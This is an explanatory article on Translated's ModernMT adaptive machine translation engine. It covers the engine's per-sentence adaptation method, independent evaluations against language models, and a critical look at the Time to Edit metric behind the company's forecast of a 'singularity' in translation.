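# ModernMT and Time to Edit: Translated's adaptive machine translation and its forecast of human-level quality

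## Translated, its translators and the history of ModernMT

ModernMT is a machine translation system from Translated, a translation company in Rome. It adjusts each translation to what a particular translator or client has approved before, and it learns from corrections as the translator makes them. Translated also measures how long professionals take to correct machine output, and calls the average, in seconds per word of the original text, Time to Edit. That average fell for years along a nearly straight line. In December 2022 Translated announced that, if the trend continued, within several years its best translators would spend no more time correcting a machine's translation than a colleague's. At the current rate, the average would reach one second per word around 2028, according to TNW's *AI translation firm unveils ‘world-first’ timeline to singularity* (2023). Translated calls that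 point "singularity", a much narrower use of the word than its usual meaning of machines overtaking human intelligence in general.

### One sentence in a translator's day

Suppose an Italian translator is working on a power tool manual that includes the line "Press the release button." She uses a CAT (computer-assisted translation) tool, which splits a document into segments, usually sentences, and shows each one beside a space for its translation. Translated's freelancers use a CAT tool called Matecat. *The MateCat Tool* (Federico, Bertoldi and colleagues, 2014) described it when CAT tools were already the dominant technology in the industry.

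When she opens the segment, Matecat searches a translation memory (TM), which stores source sentences with their approved translations. If someone has translated the same sentence before, Matecat shows her the old translation. If the memory holds only a similar sentence, Matecat shows her that as a "fuzzy" match. Matecat also requests a suggestion from a machine translation engine, and fills the editing field with the best match or suggestion. Most engines now use neural machine translation (NMT), in which a neural network learns to translate from large numbers of sentence pairs.

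Suppose the machine suggests "Premi il pulsante di rilascio." The Italian is correct, but this manufacturer writes its instructions in the infinitive and has its own name for the button, so the translator changes the line to "Premere il pulsante di sblocco." This checking and correcting is called post-editing. Her finished sentence is stored in the translation memory with the English original. Matecat also logs how long she had the segment open, which suggestions she saw and which one she edited, and Time to Edit is based on records of this kind.

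An ordinary engine would offer her "premi" and "rilascio" again on the next page. ModernMT's makers set out to prevent exactly that.

Researchers without such a log usually score an engine automatically, by comparing its output with a reference translation. BLEU measures the overlap in word sequences and ChrF the overlap in character sequences, and a higher score is better on both. With her version as the reference, BLEU would count "il pulsante di" as a match but not "premi" against "premere", while ChrF would give partial credit for the letters the two words share. Neither score measures how long the correction took.

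### The company and its records

Marco Trombetti, a computer scientist, and Isabelle Andrieu, a linguist, founded Translated in 1999. Trombetti described it in MultiLingual's *The approaching singularity* as one of the first translation services to operate purely over the internet. He told the trade news site Slator that its revenues had reached $42 million by 2020, and in June 2021 the investment firm Ardian put $25 million into the company. Its customers include Google, Airbnb and Uber.

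Translated's translators are freelancers. Fairwork, an Oxford research project that rates online work platforms, assessed the company in *Translated (Cloudwork)*. It found that the translators receive job offers by email and can refuse them without harming their standing, and that the vast majority earn more than the local minimum wage.

Translated uses software called T-Rank to propose a translator for each job. According to the company's *T-Rank™ helps us find the perfect translator for you*, it ranks the 805,399 people then registered with Translated on more than 30 factors, such as the quality and punctuality of their earlier work, their daily output and their subject knowledge. A project manager makes the final choice. If the manager rejects T-Rank's candidate, the system records the refusal. After delivery, the manager and a reviser score the work, and these scores affect later rankings.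 T-Rank matters to the forecast because Translated uses it to identify its "highest-performing" translators, the group of 136,000 whose editing times it published.

Translated began collecting translations on a large scale before it built Matecat or ModernMT. It runs MyMemory, a free, shared translation memory on the web. Trombetti (2009), in *Creating the world’s largest Translation Memory*, put contributions at 30 words a second for a year, or about a billion words, and judged that too little because human translators produce tens of billions of words a year. He named privacy and intellectual property as barriers to contribution and offered private memories as one remedy. MyMemory now holds more than 40 billion words, much of it from public documents of the European Union and the United Nations, according to Translated Labs' *Language tools, by language enthusiasts*.

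Matecat, a European research project, followed and ran from November 2011 to October 2014. Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), a research institute in Trento, led it, with Translated, the University of Edinburgh and the Université du Maine as partners. The code is open source and the basic service is free. TNW reported that, in return, users supply data that Translated uses to improve its models.

Translated sells the translation, selects the translators, runs the software they work in and, since 2018, has supplied much of the machine output they correct. *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* therefore draws on data that few others could have assembled, more than 2 billion edits from paid work, whereas academic studies have mostly had to rely on automatic scores. But Translated also has a stake in the result, because a falling Time to Edit is good publicity for an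 engine it sells. Alongside the forecast, it predicted at least a tenfold rise in requests for professional translation and a hundredfold rise in demand for machine translation, and it sells both. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, but Translated chose the sample and did the timing itself, and it had the most to gain from the result.

### From phrase tables to neural networks

ModernMT started in January 2015 as a three-year project with a €3 million grant from Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme. Translated led it. The other partners were FBK, the University of Edinburgh and TAUS, a Dutch think tank for the language industry (Germann, Barbu and colleagues, 2016, *Modern MT*). The goal stated in CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, was to merge translation memory and machine translation into a single product that needed no initial training phase.

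Bertoldi, Caroselli and Federico explained in *The ModernMT Project* (2018) that a generic engine such as Google Translate does well on average but badly on a client's own terminology. A custom engine is more accurate, but clients differ so finely in their usage that an agency could need thousands of custom engines. The team therefore wanted one engine that would behave like a custom engine for each client.

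Their original plan used phrase-based translation, the leading statistical method of the time. Such a system breaks a sentence into short runs of words, looks up possible translations for each in a table compiled from past translations, and uses a statistical model of the target language to choose the combination that reads best. Marcello Federico of FBK, the project's scientific coordinator, described ModernMT's version in slides for a Boston workshop in March 2018. A "context analyser" compared the document being translated with every stored translation memory and gave each memory a weight. The engine then drew its phrases from the best-matching memories first. In Federico's (2018) example, the English word "party" should become the French "fête" next to "We are going out" and "parti" next to "We approved the law". Since the engine consulted the memories directly, adding a new one took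 little longer than uploading it.

In September 2016 Google unveiled its neural system. Federico told Slator that some of the team began to doubt that the project was feasible, so they had translators evaluate Google's Chinese-to-English output and found it "very far from human quality". He maintained then that adaptive phrase-based translation was still ahead in many uses. Alessandro Cattelan of Translated said that his company cared most about finishing the product, even with some compromises on research, while the academic partners wanted longer development cycles.

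The January 2017 prototype's results show why the team could think its phrase-based system was still competitive. On a benchmark made up largely of software and institutional texts, the prototype trained 12 times as fast as Moses, the standard open-source phrase-based system, and 100 times as fast as a neural system. It scored one BLEU point above Moses and half a point below an adapted neural system. Federico wrote in his slides that the team had "believed" phrase-based translation was competitive on technical text but "finally realised" that neural quality was superior. The team completed the phrase-based release anyway, then switched to neural translation. It released the neural code in October 2017 and engines for 14 translation directions in November.

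These specialists had a working product and careful benchmarks but were still slow to see that a rival method had overtaken theirs, which is an awkward precedent for anyone forecasting in this field.

### Prices, privacy and later versions

Translated and FBK founded a company in 2017 to turn the research into a business. ModernMT's launch date depends on which release is counted. Translated's *Lara 3 Overview* (2026) gives 2016, the year of the test release. By May 2018, Bertoldi and colleagues were describing a hosted service for enterprises that supported nine language pairs. Jost Zetzsche, who writes about translation technology for the American Translators Association, put the first commercial release in early 2019.

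In his 2021 column, the most useful outside account of those early years, Zetzsche wrote that ModernMT arrived with two major problems: it was "outrageously priced", and it used customers' data for general training. Pooling data was part of the original design. The introduction to the open-source ModernMT code describes an engine trained on all available projects, customer data and memories in one folder. This is unremarkable inside a single agency, but in a hosted service it meant that one customer's translations could improve a competitor's results.

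After criticism from many sides, and with few customers, the company overhauled its pricing and its use of customer data. By 2021 it had ended the cross-training and used each customer's uploads for that customer alone. It charged businesses between $8 and $50 per million characters and freelancers $25 a month. Zetzsche also reported that Tommi Nieminen, who develops the rival free OPUS-CAT tools, had told him that in his own tests OPUS-CAT matched or beat every other trainable engine except ModernMT.

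The company still promises, in ModernMT's *The world's leading enterprise translation AI*, never to use a client's translations to train the baseline engine or another client's engine. Prices stayed similar. According to ModernMT's *APIs for enterprises, plugins for translators*, in January 2026 the adaptive service cost $15 per million characters and the freelance licence was still $25 a month, now with a limit of 150,000 words. Agencies that wanted unlimited projects and memories paid $100 per million characters.

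In May 2022 Translated bought out the other founders and the employees who held shares, and ModernMT became an in-house product. Public work on the code stopped soon afterwards. When Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, checked the repository two years later, the last change was dated 7 July 2022. The free code had only ever been part of the product; the paid edition had a better adaptation algorithm and ready-made models trained on billions of words. The introduction to the free code gives the project's purpose as moving machine translation "toward singularity", so ModernMT was probably using the word before Translated published any data on how near that point might be.

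Version 7 replaced version 6 in July 2023, at the same prices and in 200 languages. Its main new feature was a technique that gives professional translations more weight in training than text from the web. Translated's *Introducing Trust Attention for Unprecedented Quality in Machine Translation* (2023) advertised a quality gain of "up to 42%"; the average across the 50 main languages was 16.5%, by ModernMT's own account. The new version also let companies enforce their own glossaries and could take into account up to 100,000 words of a document. In May 2024 Translated made ModernMT the free default engine in Matecat for anyone who logged in. More recently the default has been "ModernMT lite", which lacks the advanced features, according to Matecat's *Available Machine Translation Providers*.

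### Replacement by Lara

Translated launched ModernMT's successor, Lara, on 4 November 2024. Lara is based on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Translated's *The Power of Languages* (2024) presents Lara as combining the fluency of such models with the accuracy of machine translation. The third generation, Lara 3, became generally available on 16 October 2026, according to Translated's *What's New?* (2026).

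Translated is now moving ModernMT's users to Lara. According to its *ModernMT is evolving*, it will retire the plugins that connect ModernMT to Trados and memoQ, two CAT tools from other companies. Its latest notice, *Move from ModernMT to Lara without losing your Translation Memories*, sets 31 December 2026 as the end of the migration window and guarantees existing keys and workflows only until then. Customers choose a day for the move, and Translated blocks their ModernMT account while it transfers their translation memories to Lara, where they then continue working. Translated says ModernMT "is not shutting down" but evolving into Lara, though customers who have built ModernMT into their own software must still replace their ModernMT calls with Lara ones.

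A feature comparison in Translated's sales material, *Switch from ModernMT to Lara Translate*, marks "Adapt to Context" as "Not available" in ModernMT, though the company had for years sold ModernMT on that ability.

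## How ModernMT adapts to a translator's corrections

ModernMT's makers wanted a single engine because a general model doesn't follow each client's terminology and a custom model for every client costs too much to maintain. ModernMT's *Understanding Adaptive Machine Translation* lists other problems with custom models. Clients often have too few past translations to influence a large model, a single client may need separate engines for support pages, marketing and contracts, and retraining must wait for enough new corrections. ModernMT sells the alternative, so it has an incentive to emphasize these problems.

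Farajian, Turchi and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Multi-Domain Neural Machine Translation through Unsupervised Adaptation* that translation requests rarely arrive with a label for their subject, so even an agency with a full set of custom models may not know which one to use. They instead built a custom model for every sentence and discarded it afterwards. Bertoldi and colleagues named this method, called instance-based adaptation, as the one behind ModernMT's neural version.

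### One sentence, one temporary model

The method needs a general model and a pool of past translations. For each new sentence, it runs through five steps:

1. Lucene, an open-source search library, finds a large set of past source sentences that share words with the new one. It gives rare words more weight but ignores word order, so "Press the release button" and "Release the press button" would get the same score.
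2. The program re-ranks these candidates by sentence-level BLEU, which does take word sequences into account. BLEU here compares one English sentence with another, not a translation with its reference.
3. The program copies the general model and briefly trains the copy on the best match and its stored translation.
4. The copy translates the new sentence.
5. The program discards the copy and starts the next sentence from the general model.

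If the search finds nothing, the general model translates unaided.

In 2016, Li, Zhang and Zong proposed a similar scheme that used 128 training pairs whenever no close match turned up. Farajian and colleagues rebuilt it and got the same overall score with one pair, 53.2 BLEU on their development set, so they kept the single-pair version because it was faster.

### How far to move the weights

A neural network's output depends on its weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts. Each training step changes a weight w by

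Δw = −η × (1/|B|) × Σ ∂L(s, t)/∂w

B is a batch of sentence pairs, each with a source s and a translation t, and the sum runs over these pairs. The learning rate η sets the step size. L is the loss, the negative log-likelihood −log p(t | s), where p is the probability the model gives the stored translation. The loss falls as that probability rises, so a step against the gradient makes the stored translation more likely. Farajian and colleagues call L the log-likelihood, without the minus sign. Taken literally, their rule would make the stored translation less likely. With one pair in the batch, the mean gradient is that pair's gradient.

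The loss for a sentence is the sum of the losses for its words. Suppose the general model gives a probability of 0.95 to "pulsante" and 0.05 to "sblocco" in the translator's corrected line, "Premere il pulsante di sblocco." With natural logarithms, "pulsante" adds about 0.05 to the loss and "sblocco" about 3. Training therefore adjusts the model more to make "sblocco" likely, a word the translator had to type herself.

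The learning rate is difficult to choose when the model adapts to only one example. A low rate leaves the old wording in place, while a high one can bring in words that don't belong in the new sentence. Farajian and colleagues set the rate according to how similar the example is to the new sentence. They tried a range of rates on the development set and, for each band of similarity, kept the one with the largest gain over the general model. Matches with a similarity below 0.1 got a rate of 0.01, and those above 0.9 got 0.5.

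They set the number of passes over the example in the same way, using more passes for closer matches, up to a maximum of nine. Beyond nine, quality fell because the copy overfitted to the stored example at the expense of the new sentence. Adjusting the learning rate alone raised the development score from 53.2 to 53.6, and adjusting the number of passes as well raised it to 57.5.

### A good match and a bad one

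In one development sentence, from the European Central Bank, a participating national central bank (NCB) could abstain from "such management" or "pool such management" with others. The pool of translated sentences contained a nearly identical one about "a euro area NCB". Its French translator had written "celle-ci", roughly "the latter", to avoid repeating "gestion" (management).

The general model translated the second option as "créer une telle gestion", or "create such management", which is both wrong and clumsy. A copy trained for one pass wrote "assumer cette gestion", which has the right verb but repeats the noun. The full method, which trains for more passes, produced "assumer celle-ci en commun", and its whole sentence matched the human reference word for word. It also used "participante", as the new sentence required, whereas a translator working from the fuzzy match would have had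 to replace "de la zone euro" by hand.

The method failed on "collapse all categories", a command from the KDE desktop software. The general model correctly translated it as "réduire toutes les catégories". The best match was "collapse all folders", stored with the translation "Groupe tous les dossiers", and the adapted copy wrongly produced "Groupe toutes les catégories". Because the two commands differ by one word, the method treated the match as close and trained heavily on it. A near-identical sentence with an unsuitable translation can therefore do more damage than a poor match.

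Farajian and colleagues attributed the error to a difference in meaning and suggested searching by meaning as well as wording. That might not have helped, because out of context "collapse" seems to mean the same thing in both commands, and the stored French may have been a bad translation.

In another case the adapted copy lost BLEU points for a correct translation. The pool contained an exact match for "this Decision is addressed to the Member States", with a French version that differed from the reference but was equally valid. The copy reproduced the stored version, as a client whose memory held only its own approved wording would have wanted.

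### Large gains on repetitive text

Farajian and colleagues tested the method from English to French. They trained the general model on about 5.8 million sentence pairs, then held out nearly 7,000 sentences from eight specialised collections and 1,000 from news. On the specialised collections, the adaptive system scored 58.4 BLEU, compared with 44.9 for the general model, 54.5 for a phrase-based system trained on the same data, and 55.6 for a set of models tuned separately to each collection. By these scores, the adaptive system gained 13.5 points over the general model, although the article's text gives 14.5.

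The tuned models had an unfair advantage because each received only sentences from its own collection. The adaptive system still beat them on all eight collections, but by only about a point or less on five of them.

| Collection | Average similarity of best match | General model | Adaptive | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gnome (software) | 70.2 | 61.5 | 94.9 | 33.4 |
| United Nations | 65.1 | 52.1 | 75.9 | 23.8 |
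| PHP (software manual) | 55.7 | 33.4 | 50.5 | 17.1 |
| EU law | 54.7 | 56.5 | 69.7 | 13.2 |
| European Central Bank | 50.5 | 46.5 | 58.7 | 12.2 |
| KDE (software) | 34.8 | 46.4 | 56.2 | 9.8 |
| OpenOffice (software) | 30.3 | 31.8 | 40.3 | 8.5 |
| Ubuntu (software) | 27.7 | 45.3 | 48.8 | 3.5 |
| News | 11.9 | 30.7 | 30.7 | 0.0 |

The more similar a collection's sentences were to those in the pool, the more the method gained. In Gnome, where the typical sentence had a close match in the pool, the adapted output was almost identical to the reference. News articles rarely repeat each other so closely, and the method gained nothing on them. The overall figure of 13.5 points therefore depends heavily on which collections were tested, and a translator of software manuals can expect much more from the method than a translator of speeches.

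The pool was also the general model's training data, so adaptation gave the model no new information. It restored details that the network had partly lost when compressing millions of pairs into its weights. A phrase-based system stores its phrases explicitly, which probably explains why it started almost ten points ahead of the general neural model. A client's private memory, by contrast, usually contains sentences that the general model has never processed.

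### From a saved correction to the next suggestion

When the translator confirms "Premere il pulsante di sblocco", her CAT tool can send the source sentence and her translation to ModernMT, which adds the pair to a memory. If the next page reads "Press and hold the release button", ModernMT can find that pair and train a temporary copy of the general model on it, which makes the copy more likely to suggest "sblocco". The general model itself doesn't change. Jost Zetzsche, in his column for the American Translators Association, described the client's data as sitting "in the middle", between the request and a base engine that the company retrained once or twice a year.

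The correction is easy to undo because it is kept only as a stored pair. ModernMT's programming guide describes a command that finds a pair by its identifier and replaces it, and later requests then use the new version. No one has to work out which weights an old preference altered. But a mistake the translator saves can also affect the next suggestion.

A client may have many memories, and ModernMT recommends a separate one for each field, such as law or medicine. As in the phrase-based version, the system weights the memories by how well they match the text. It records the weights, each at most 1, in a "context vector". For example, 37787:0.457,37784:0.2 gives memory 37787 more than twice the influence of memory 37784. The text used for matching can be a few lines before the sentence or a whole document. A user can also give certain memories the maximum weight by naming them as "hints".

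The neural version, as Federico described it in 2018, chooses its training examples by combining the memory's context score with the sentence's similarity score. A fairly close match from the right client can outrank a closer match from elsewhere. This could also help the system choose between translations like the two French versions of the EU sentence, as long as they are stored in different memories.

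Online learning is a more permanent way to learn from corrections, in which the model is trained on each correction as it arrives and keeps the change. Turchi, Negri and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous Learning from Human Post-Edits for Neural Machine Translation*, tested several versions of this on two language pairs and found significant improvements over models that stayed fixed.

Negri, Turchi and colleagues (2018), in *Online Neural Automatic Post-editing for Neural Machine Translation*, then used ModernMT's open-source software on an English-Italian technology project of about 421,000 segments and tested it on 5,472 of them. Before translating each segment, their system trained on earlier corrections of similar segments, and afterwards it trained on the new correction. This raised a general model's BLEU score from 40.3 to 45.6, and the score of a model already tuned on the project's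 416,000 earlier segments from 52.1 to 55.0. Tuning on the earlier segments alone raised the general model's score by 11.8 points, more than twice the gain from corrections.

In that experiment, Negri and colleagues used existing human translations in place of translators' corrections. These probably differ more from the machine's output than real post-edits do, since a post-editor can leave acceptable wording alone. Federico reported in his slides that adding simulated corrections to the memory helped only "marginally", perhaps because the test sets were small, and that his team's adaptive engine did not always beat specialised models.

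ModernMT's current commercial system may differ from the published versions, and its open-source introduction gives no details of the paid edition's adaptation algorithm. The 2017 experiments also used an older kind of network, and ModernMT later moved to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Translated's *Adaptive Neural Machine Translation* describes a stable "background model" and a light "foreground model" created for each context. That fits the idea of a temporary copy, but the description does not specify how many examples the system uses or how long it trains on them.

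### An independent test in 14 languages

Outsiders can still test the commercial service by giving it a translation memory and scoring its translations. Moerman, Tezcan and Macken (2026), in *Multilingual Communication in the Asylum Context*, tested it this way at Ghent University with messages for residents of asylum centres, such as reminders not to leave bicycles in the corridor. Professionals had translated 200 English messages into 14 languages. The researchers put half of the messages (358 sentences) into the memory and used the other half (423 sentences) as the test. The project's prototype already used ModernMT.

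Adding the memory raised ModernMT's average ChrF score from 63.42 to 66.60, and scores improved in 13 of the 14 languages. The gain is modest, but the memory held only 358 sentences, about the size of one short manual.

The researchers also tested language models, giving each one 15 similar examples from the same memory in its prompt. Google's general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 65.38. The best of four open models built for translation, Google's TranslateGemma-27b, averaged 62.06, which is lower than ModernMT's score without any memory.

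ModernMT with the memory beat Gemini in eight of the 14 languages and lost in the other six. It scored highest of all the systems in only six languages: Arabic, Portuguese, Romanian, Armenian, Pashto and Somali. In six of the 14 languages, including Armenian, the gap between the top two systems was too small to rule out chance.

The Georgian results are unusual. ModernMT scored 83.74 without the memory, the highest result for any language or system in the study, and 79.87 with it. Gemini scored 65.69. Moerman and colleagues suggest that Georgian's small, regular alphabet favours a score based on characters, but that cannot explain an 18-point gap between two systems writing in the same alphabet. TranslateGemma also scored slightly higher than ModernMT in Georgian on COMET, a score computed by a neural network. Georgian accounts for most of ModernMT's overall lead over Gemini, which shrinks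 from 1.22 points to about 0.2 when Georgian is excluded.

All these results rest on automatic scores. For the three languages with the least training data, Pashto, Somali and Tigrinya, ChrF and COMET barely agreed, and the researchers did not ask speakers to judge the competing translations. In an earlier evaluation in the same project, bilingual experts judged only ModernMT's output and found its Tigrinya translations too poor to use. The memory raised ModernMT's Tigrinya score from 29.48 to 34.29, still well short of Gemini's 43.00. It is unknown whether even Gemini's translations would be good enough for residents.

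### Changing the weights or changing the prompt

Gemini received the stored translations in a text prompt, which listed each retrieved English sentence with its approved translation, then the new sentence with a blank for its translation. The model continued the pattern without changing its weights. ModernMT's published method changes the weights and then discards the changes, so both approaches depend on the memory to preserve corrections. Prompting works with any model that accepts text, including one that only its owner can retrain, and the prompt can also include a glossary or another engine's draft.

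*Adaptive Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (Moslem, Haque and colleagues, 2023) compared ModernMT with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 3,070 sentences. For each sentence, the researchers gave ModernMT a separate memory of the ten closest matches and gave GPT-3.5 up to ten of those matches in its prompt. Without these examples, ModernMT did better in all four languages that both systems were tested on, but with them it kept its lead only in Arabic and fell behind GPT-3.5 in Spanish, French and Chinese.

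The examples raised ModernMT's scores by two to three BLEU points and GPT-3.5's by roughly 8 to 17. In French, ModernMT went from 47.2 to 49.2 and GPT-3.5 from 44.9 to 53.7. GPT-3.5 started lower and so had more room to improve, but that cannot fully explain its larger gains, because it finished higher than ModernMT in three languages. If the commercial ModernMT still trained on only the single best match, as the 2017 method did, it also used less of the available material.

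Similar examples help a language model partly by showing it the general kind of text it is translating. In the Ghent study, TranslateGemma-27b scored 55.77 without examples, 59.11 with 15 random ones and 62.06 with 15 similar ones, so random examples alone brought more than half the gain. The larger models scored highest with 12 to 18 examples and slightly lower with more.

A misleading example in the prompt can also make a translation worse, and researchers are working on that problem. *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps* (2026) presents a model that learns when retrieval improves a translation, instead of retrieving examples for every sentence. *Reasoning about In-Context Samples for Machine-Translation* (2026) has a language model reason through how to edit a stored translation to fit the new sentence, much as a translator does with a fuzzy match.

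Moerman and colleagues warned that models released since the one in the Ghent comparison could widen or narrow the gaps. The study did not include ModernMT's successor, Lara, which still relies on stored corrections. According to Lara Translate's *Manage Translation Memories*, users can save each translation pair with the sentences before and after it. Those sentences could show whether "collapse" came from a menu of folders or a report on a bridge.

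## How Time to Edit is measured

BLEU and ChrF leave out the time a correction takes, which Translated has measured by a standard method since 2011. Its formula for one segment is

Time to Edit = seconds spent checking and correcting the segment ÷ number of words in the source segment

A 20-word segment that takes a translator 40 seconds scores 2 seconds per word, and lower scores are better. The measured time includes reading, so the score cannot reach zero while a person still checks the text, although Translated's *Time to Edit (TTE)* describes the "singularity" as the point where the score approaches zero.

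Segment length still affects the score after dividing by the number of words. Federico, Cattelan and Trombetti (2012), in *Measuring User Productivity in Machine Translation Enhanced Computer Assisted Translation*, tested a forerunner of the measure on 12 professionals translating from English into German and Italian. With machine suggestions available, a segment took about 4 seconds plus 3.6 seconds for each word. By that estimate, a five-word button label takes 4.4 seconds per word and a 20-word sentence takes 3.8, even if the engine translates both equally well. Translated does not specify whether it averages the scores of individual segments, which would give short labels more weight, or divides total time by total words.

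### Why time people instead of scoring text

Suppose a power tool manual calls for a 15 mm drill bit and the engine writes 16 mm. The edit distance, which is the number of changes needed to turn the machine's version into the final one, is a single character, and BLEU falls only slightly. But the translator has to compare the figures to find the mistake, and may have to check a parts list before correcting it. Translated argues that automatic scores overrate such sentences because they don't measure this effort. Based on over 20 years in business, it also considers Time to Edit much more reliable than BLEU or COMET, but it has published no side-by-side comparison.

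Outside research supports the complaint about edit distance. Terribile (2023), in *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*, analysed records from TranslateMedia, another translation company, covering 90 million words translated by 879 linguists in 11 language pairs between January 2019 and June 2021. About 24 million of those words were post-edited machine output. Edit distance did not correlate strongly with speed, and Terribile concluded that companies cannot use it as a proxy for productivity.

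The evidence on BLEU is more mixed. *Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editor Productivity* (Sanchez-Torron and Koehn, 2016) found that each extra BLEU point saved English-Spanish translators 0.16 seconds per word, or about 3–4%. In Slator's *Machine Translation Quality and Post Editing Speed Research*, Tamchyna described the effect of engine quality on speed in his team's experiment as "rather weak". He suspected that noise in the editing times had obscured the effect and that larger studies might average the noise out; Translated's sample is larger than his team's.

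### The sample and the recorded decline

The more than 2 billion edits in that sample come from the 136,000 freelancers selected with T-Rank, an average of nearly 15,000 each. The translators could choose their engine. They edited output from Google's statistical system in 2015–2016, then from Google's neural system, and from 2018 onwards increasingly from ModernMT. Translated reports that almost all the translators came to prefer ModernMT.

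Translated counted only completed jobs of high quality, and only segments with no match in the translation memory. The target language had to be English, French, German, Spanish, Italian or Portuguese, for which engines have plenty of training data. It then removed:

- segments that the translator did not edit, because "they don't provide information about TTE";
- segments that took more than 10 seconds per word, which suggest an interruption or unusual difficulty;
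- conversions between variants of one language, such as British to American English;
- jobs for large customers, whose customised engines and memories bring the time far below average.

The rule about memory matches excludes the sentences where ModernMT's adaptation helps most, so the average mainly reflects how well the engines translate new material. Translated does not report how many of the 2 billion edits remained after these exclusions.

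According to TNW, the average Time to Edit fell from around 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 to 2 seconds in 2022, or from about 1,030 words per hour to 1,800. MultiLingual's *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance* put the average at around three seconds in 2017 and just over two in 2022. Both imply a fall of about 0.2 seconds a year. MultiLingual describes the fall as "a little more than one-tenth of a second per year", which is too low for the figures it gives.

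### How much editing time varies anyway

A fall of 1.5 seconds per word is large, but translators, languages and texts can differ by as much. *DivEMT* (2022) is a controlled study of 18 professionals, three for each of six target languages. They worked on the same 112 short English documents, about 9,600 words in all. Each translator did some documents from scratch, some by correcting Google Translate and some by correcting mBART-50, an open-source engine with lower automatic scores. The study reports words per minute, which convert to these times:

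| Target language | From scratch (seconds per word) | Correcting Google Translate | Correcting mBART-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 4.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Turkish | 3.4 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Arabic | 4.6 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| Italian | 6.8 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Vietnamese | 5.9 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Ukrainian | 7.5 | 4.9 | 6.1 |

In every language the better engine saved time, which supports using editing time to compare engines. But with Google Translate, the gap between Dutch and Ukrainian is 2.8 seconds, nearly twice the decline in Translated's Time to Edit over seven years. With only three translators per language, the study cannot separate the effect of the language from the speed of the individual translators. The Italian translators took twice as long as the Turkish ones even when translating from scratch.

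*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at individual differences. Of its 42 professional translators, 24 did the main editing, 12 into Italian and 12 into Dutch. These 24 corrected the same 64 documents, which were biomedical abstracts and social media posts, and three-quarters of the translators had probable errors highlighted on the screen. A statistical model of editing time explained 93% of the variance when it included the identity of the translator and the segment, but only 41% without them. Translators who were fast in a trial round stayed fast in the main one, whatever highlights they had. Translated supplied some of the translators, and its research centre, Imminent, paid for the data collection.

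The TranslateMedia records also show this spread in ordinary commercial work. Terribile found that the middle half of post-editing jobs ran at 530 to 1,440 words per hour, or 6.8 to 2.5 seconds per word. Post-editing was on average 66% faster than translating from scratch, but this ranged from 7% slower (English to Swedish) to 130% faster (English to French).

Translated's 2022 average of 2 seconds is faster than at least three-quarters of those jobs, even though Translated had excluded segments that needed no editing or had memory matches, which are usually the quickest. Translated's selection of translators, 10-second limit and easier languages may explain some of the difference. TranslateMedia's texts were also mostly marketing copy, which may be slower to edit. The comparison is a reason not to treat 2 seconds as the normal speed of professional post-editing.

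Averaging over billions of edits almost cancels out random variation between people and sentences, but a steady change in who is translating or what they are translating still affects the average, however large the sample.

### The missing unedited segments

Time to Edit leaves out unedited segments, which is the oddest choice in its design. The formula can handle them, since a translator who reads a 20-word suggestion for 20 seconds and accepts it has spent 1 second per word. A better engine should also produce more of these segments.

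In an invented example, all segments are equally long, and translators always spend 3 seconds per word on segments they edit and 1 second per word on those they accept unchanged. Only the share of unedited segments changes between two years.

| | Unedited share | Average for edited segments only | Average for all segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier year | 20% | 3.0 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.6 |
| Later year | 60% | 3.0 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 |

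The translators' work has fallen by almost a third, and the filtered average hasn't moved.

The share of machine-translated sentences that translators leave unchanged can be large enough to matter. In *DivEMT*, translators accepted roughly a quarter of Google Translate's sentences unchanged in Dutch and Italian, but only about 3% in Ukrainian and Vietnamese.

A company might reasonably distrust unedited segments, because it can't easily tell from a log whether a translator read the suggestion carefully or clicked "confirm" by accident. Translated's own people used a milder filter in 2012. Federico and colleagues removed segments that took less than half a second per word, which made up 2% of their data, and kept other suggestions that translators had accepted unchanged. Their upper limit was also looser, at 30 seconds per word instead of 10.

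The filter also fits badly with the forecast. Translated's target of one second per word is the time a professional needs to check a translation that requires no editing, but the sample excludes such translations. An edited segment takes the same time to read, plus the time to correct it, so the average should stay above the target however good the engine becomes. If the engine were perfect, the sample would be empty. The published average can approach one second per word only if the remaining corrections become almost instantaneous or translators read faster.

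This suggests that the recorded decline understates the engines' progress, because easy sentences drop out of the sample as the engines improve. The 10-second limit probably hides some progress too, since it would have removed more slow work in the early years than in the later ones. But filters can also change results in unexpected ways. In TranslateMedia's English-Polish work, post-editing saved 18% of the time on average, but after Terribile removed the extreme values, it took 4% longer than translating from scratch.

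The argument that the decline is an understatement also depends on translators having kept the same habits. If they began making small optional changes to sentences they would once have accepted, quick edits would enter the sample and lower the average even if the engine had not improved. Editing habits do vary, and Sarti and colleagues found the decision to leave machine output alone "highly subjective". *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compared translators with language-technology experts and found that the translators changed only about 8% of the machine's wording, while the experts' rate was more than ten percentage points higher. Yearly figures for the share of unedited segments would help show whether translators' habits changed, but Translated has not published them.

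### What else changed between 2015 and 2022

Translated criticizes edit distance and similar scores because they don't account for the type of content, the translator's competence or the expected turnaround time. All three also affect Time to Edit. If customers set tighter deadlines, translators may work faster and polish less. If the work shifts from literature to product listings, the average can fall with no change in the engine. Translators also gain experience with post-editing, and many were still new to it in 2015.

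ModernMT's *The March Towards AI Singularity and Why It Matters* stresses that nobody forced translators to use machine translation and that they used it only where it was useful. In the early years they may therefore have avoided using it for difficult texts, which would make the first averages look too good and the decline too small. ModernMT also says the decline depends heavily on an engine that learns from corrections, so the later averages reflect both general progress in machine translation and the benefit of Translated's own feedback system.

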